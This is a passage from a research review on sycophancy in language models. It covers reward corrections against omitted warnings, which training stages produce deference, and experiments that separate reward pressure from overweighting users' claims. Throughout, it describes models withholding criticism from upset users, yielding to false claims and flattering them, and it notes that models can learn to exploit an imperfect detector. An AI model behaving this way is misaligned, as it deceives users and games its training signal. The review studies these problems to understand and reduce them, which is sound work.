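Here m₁ is the average of e^(β·r) over silent replies and m₀ is the average over candid ones. In the simple example, λ is 0.7 for the displeased user, which cancels the penalty and returns omission to 40%. For the calm user, λ is zero because training already reduces omission.

This correction provably gives the model closest to the one uncorrected training would have produced, among all models that omit no more than the starting model did. It changes the balance between silent and candid replies but not the preferences within each group, so training can still favour a clear warning over a muddled one. The correction only prevents training from increasing omissions, so a model that withheld 40% of its warnings before training may continue to do so.

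Calculating a separate λ for every prompt would take a lot of computation, so they also propose a single value for all prompts with a mistaken user. This would not remove a displeasure effect, because the deduction would be the same for calm and displeased users and the difference between their penalties would still be 0.9. If half the users are calm and half displeased, a λ of about 0.27 brings average omission back to 40% with β = 1, but the model would omit the warning for 29% of calm users and 51% of displeased ones.

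The correction also needs a program that can detect the behaviour. Shapira and colleagues note that neutrality is hard to distinguish from soft endorsement, and that training against an imperfect detector can teach a model to exploit the detector's errors. Omission is presumably harder to detect than agreement, because detecting it requires knowing what the reply should have mentioned. Papadatos and Freedman earlier succeeded in subtracting a sycophancy score, but their work involved opinions of poems, where this problem barely arises.

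### Does optimising the reward increase sycophancy?

Shapira and colleagues tested their theory by dividing prompts into those where a reward model scored agreement higher on average and those where it scored correction higher. When they used best-of-N sampling on new replies, agreement with the user's mistake became more common on the first group as N grew and less common on the second. A model trained with reinforcement learning was also more sycophantic than the version it started from.

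Part of this result is nearly guaranteed, because choosing replies by their scores favours whatever scores well. It is more informative that scores for replies written to specification predicted what happened with another model's ordinary replies. Like the other tests, this one didn't measure omission.

Results from a commercial reward model are more mixed. Sharma and colleagues used Claude 2's reward model to pick the best of up to 32 replies from an earlier Claude model. When it had more replies to choose from, the chosen replies deferred less to users' suggested answers and were less likely to repeat a user's misattribution of a poem without correcting it. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, however, repeating such errors became more common, as did adjusting feedback on a text to suit the user's opinion of it.

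Of these tests, the poem test comes closest to testing withheld correction, and its results moved in opposite directions under the same reward model. A penalty on each prompt can't explain that alone. The starting models differed, and reinforcement learning changes weights that affect every kind of conversation, so a habit rewarded in one kind can spread to another. The theorem doesn't account for this spread because it treats each prompt separately.

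Sharma and colleagues also found sycophancy before reinforcement learning began. They argue that a reward model that strongly discouraged sycophancy should have removed it during training, but it remained. This is reasonable evidence that the reward was too lenient, though weak training or an already firmly established habit could produce the same result.

### What models learn before reward training

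Developers usually train a language model in stages. It first learns to predict large amounts of text, which produces a base model. It then learns to imitate example replies, and after that it learns from preferences. If the disagreement penalty were the main reason models withhold disagreement, most of that behaviour should appear at the preference stage.

In the three model families that Yang and colleagues followed, most of the sycophancy appeared before preference training. The sycophancy score after the imitation stage was already at least 92% of the score after preference training, and where preference training raised the score, it did so by 4.2 points on average. Accepting the user's framing, the measure closest to omitting disagreement, was already common in the base models and changed little afterwards in most of them. In one family, agreement with users' opinions rose most during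 a later stage that rewards checkable answers.

Reward models may still be partly responsible. Many of the example replies came from commercial models that had already been through preference training. A new model that imitates those replies could inherit the effects of a penalty without ever being scored by the reward model that applied it.

Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, help explain why studies disagree about the origin of sycophancy. They tested 13 versions of open models and found two behaviours with different origins. One, a shift towards an answer suggested in the question, was already present in every base model. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) reports other research finding that this tendency begins within the first few billion words and word fragments of one model's training.

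When the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", base models mostly kept their correct answers. Every version with further training gave them up more often, including those that had only been through the imitation stage. Preference training then reduced this behaviour in one model family and increased it in another.

Counting changed answers can also be misleading. Yao and colleagues separate how firmly a model holds its answer from how hard a suggestion pushes it:

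lead = log(probability of its own answer) − log(probability of the suggested answer)

push = lead before the suggestion − lead after it

Suppose a model gives its own answer a probability of 70% and the user's answer 20%, a lead of about 1.25 in log probability. A push of 2 towards the user's answer changes the model's choice. If the probabilities are 95% and 2%, the lead is about 3.9 and the same push isn't enough. Later training made the models much more confident in their own answers, so they could change their answers less often without giving the user's opinion any less weight. Studies that count only changed answers may therefore understate how much training increases deference.

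There is also evidence that preference training can have a large effect. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), the rate at which a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model gave in to users more than doubled during preference training. Yang and colleagues saw the same model's rate rise only from 60.5% to 63.8% at that stage, but they used different questions and rebuttals.

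The doubling occurred even though the training data showed no obvious preference for agreement. One language model had written the preferred replies and another the rejected ones. Across 15 trained models, the ratio between those two models' own rates of sycophancy predicted how sycophantic the new model became. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) describes an attempt to find the responsible examples, but removing 30,000 pairs reduced the sycophancy only slightly. Preference training can apparently make a model more sycophantic even when the recorded choices show no penalty on disagreement.

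### Are models just updating on what users tell them?

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad offer a rival explanation for deference on factual questions. A useful model has to revise its answers when it receives new information. On their account, sycophancy occurs when a model gives a user's unsupported claim too much weight as evidence, whether or not the model tends to seek approval.

Their experiments described earlier support this, because models also followed false claims from other sources and deferred about as much when only an independent grader would see the answer. In another test, the user and a more credible source backed different wrong answers, and models that changed their answer usually sided with the source.

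The researchers then looked in two open models for a mechanism shared by deference to users and acceptance of corrections from reliable sources. They set to zero 1,000 weights, out of billions, that they had identified as important for deference. The models deferred less to users but were also less likely to accept corrections from reliable sources, while their general abilities remained largely intact. A separate search for weights that support updating from reliable sources, which used no claims from users, found about a third of the same weights. Repeating the original search with different examples found 70–85% of them, so the overlap between the two behaviours is substantial but far from complete.

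This explanation works less well for withheld criticism. A user's loneliness made models less likely to criticise how they had treated somebody else, although it is no evidence that they behaved well. Likewise, the borrower's irritation has no bearing on the risks of the loan. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad found no consistent evidence that factual deference shares a mechanism with excessive praise or validation. Such praise and validation seem closer to sparing an upset user's feelings.

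The two explanations are also compatible, because a reward penalty during training could cause the updating. Reward training could teach a model to give users' claims more weight, and that habit could persist when no user is watching. The grader experiment therefore can't rule out the reward as a cause.

### Telling the explanations apart

*Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) distinguishes pressure independence from evidence responsiveness. A model is pressure-independent if its replies stay the same when social pressure changes but the evidence doesn't. It is evidence-responsive if its replies change when the evidence does. As with state-invariance, the useful version of pressure independence concerns only whether the reply still contains the correction, not its tone.

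Varying pressure and evidence separately would produce different predictions. The table assumes a reward penalty that grows with the user's displeasure.

| Test | If the reward penalty is the cause | If the model overweights claims |
|---|---|---|
| Make the user annoyed without adding a claim | More omission | Little change |
| Give the user better evidence, with the same mood | Little change | More omission |
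| After a silent reply, ask for a neutral assessment of the plan | The model still identifies the mistake | The model is more likely to accept the plan |
| Train again from the same starting model with the penalty removed | Less omission | Little change |

The neutral assessment would show whether a model has changed its answer or is withholding it. Li and colleagues come close to this test. The models they studied criticised conduct in a neutral setting and then omitted the criticism when replying to the user, but the two judgements came from separate conversations.

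Only retraining tests the reward directly. The first three results could also come from imitation, because people often avoid criticising someone who is upset, and a model can learn this from their writing. A developer could train two copies of the same model on the same prompts, with rewards that differ only in the disagreement penalty. If all replies to a prompt that omit the disagreement share one score, and all replies that voice it share another, the theory predicts that the log-odds of omission should differ between the two copies by β times the penalty. If the difference were no larger on prompts with larger penalties, the penalty would be a poor explanation, however often the trained assistant withheld disagreement.
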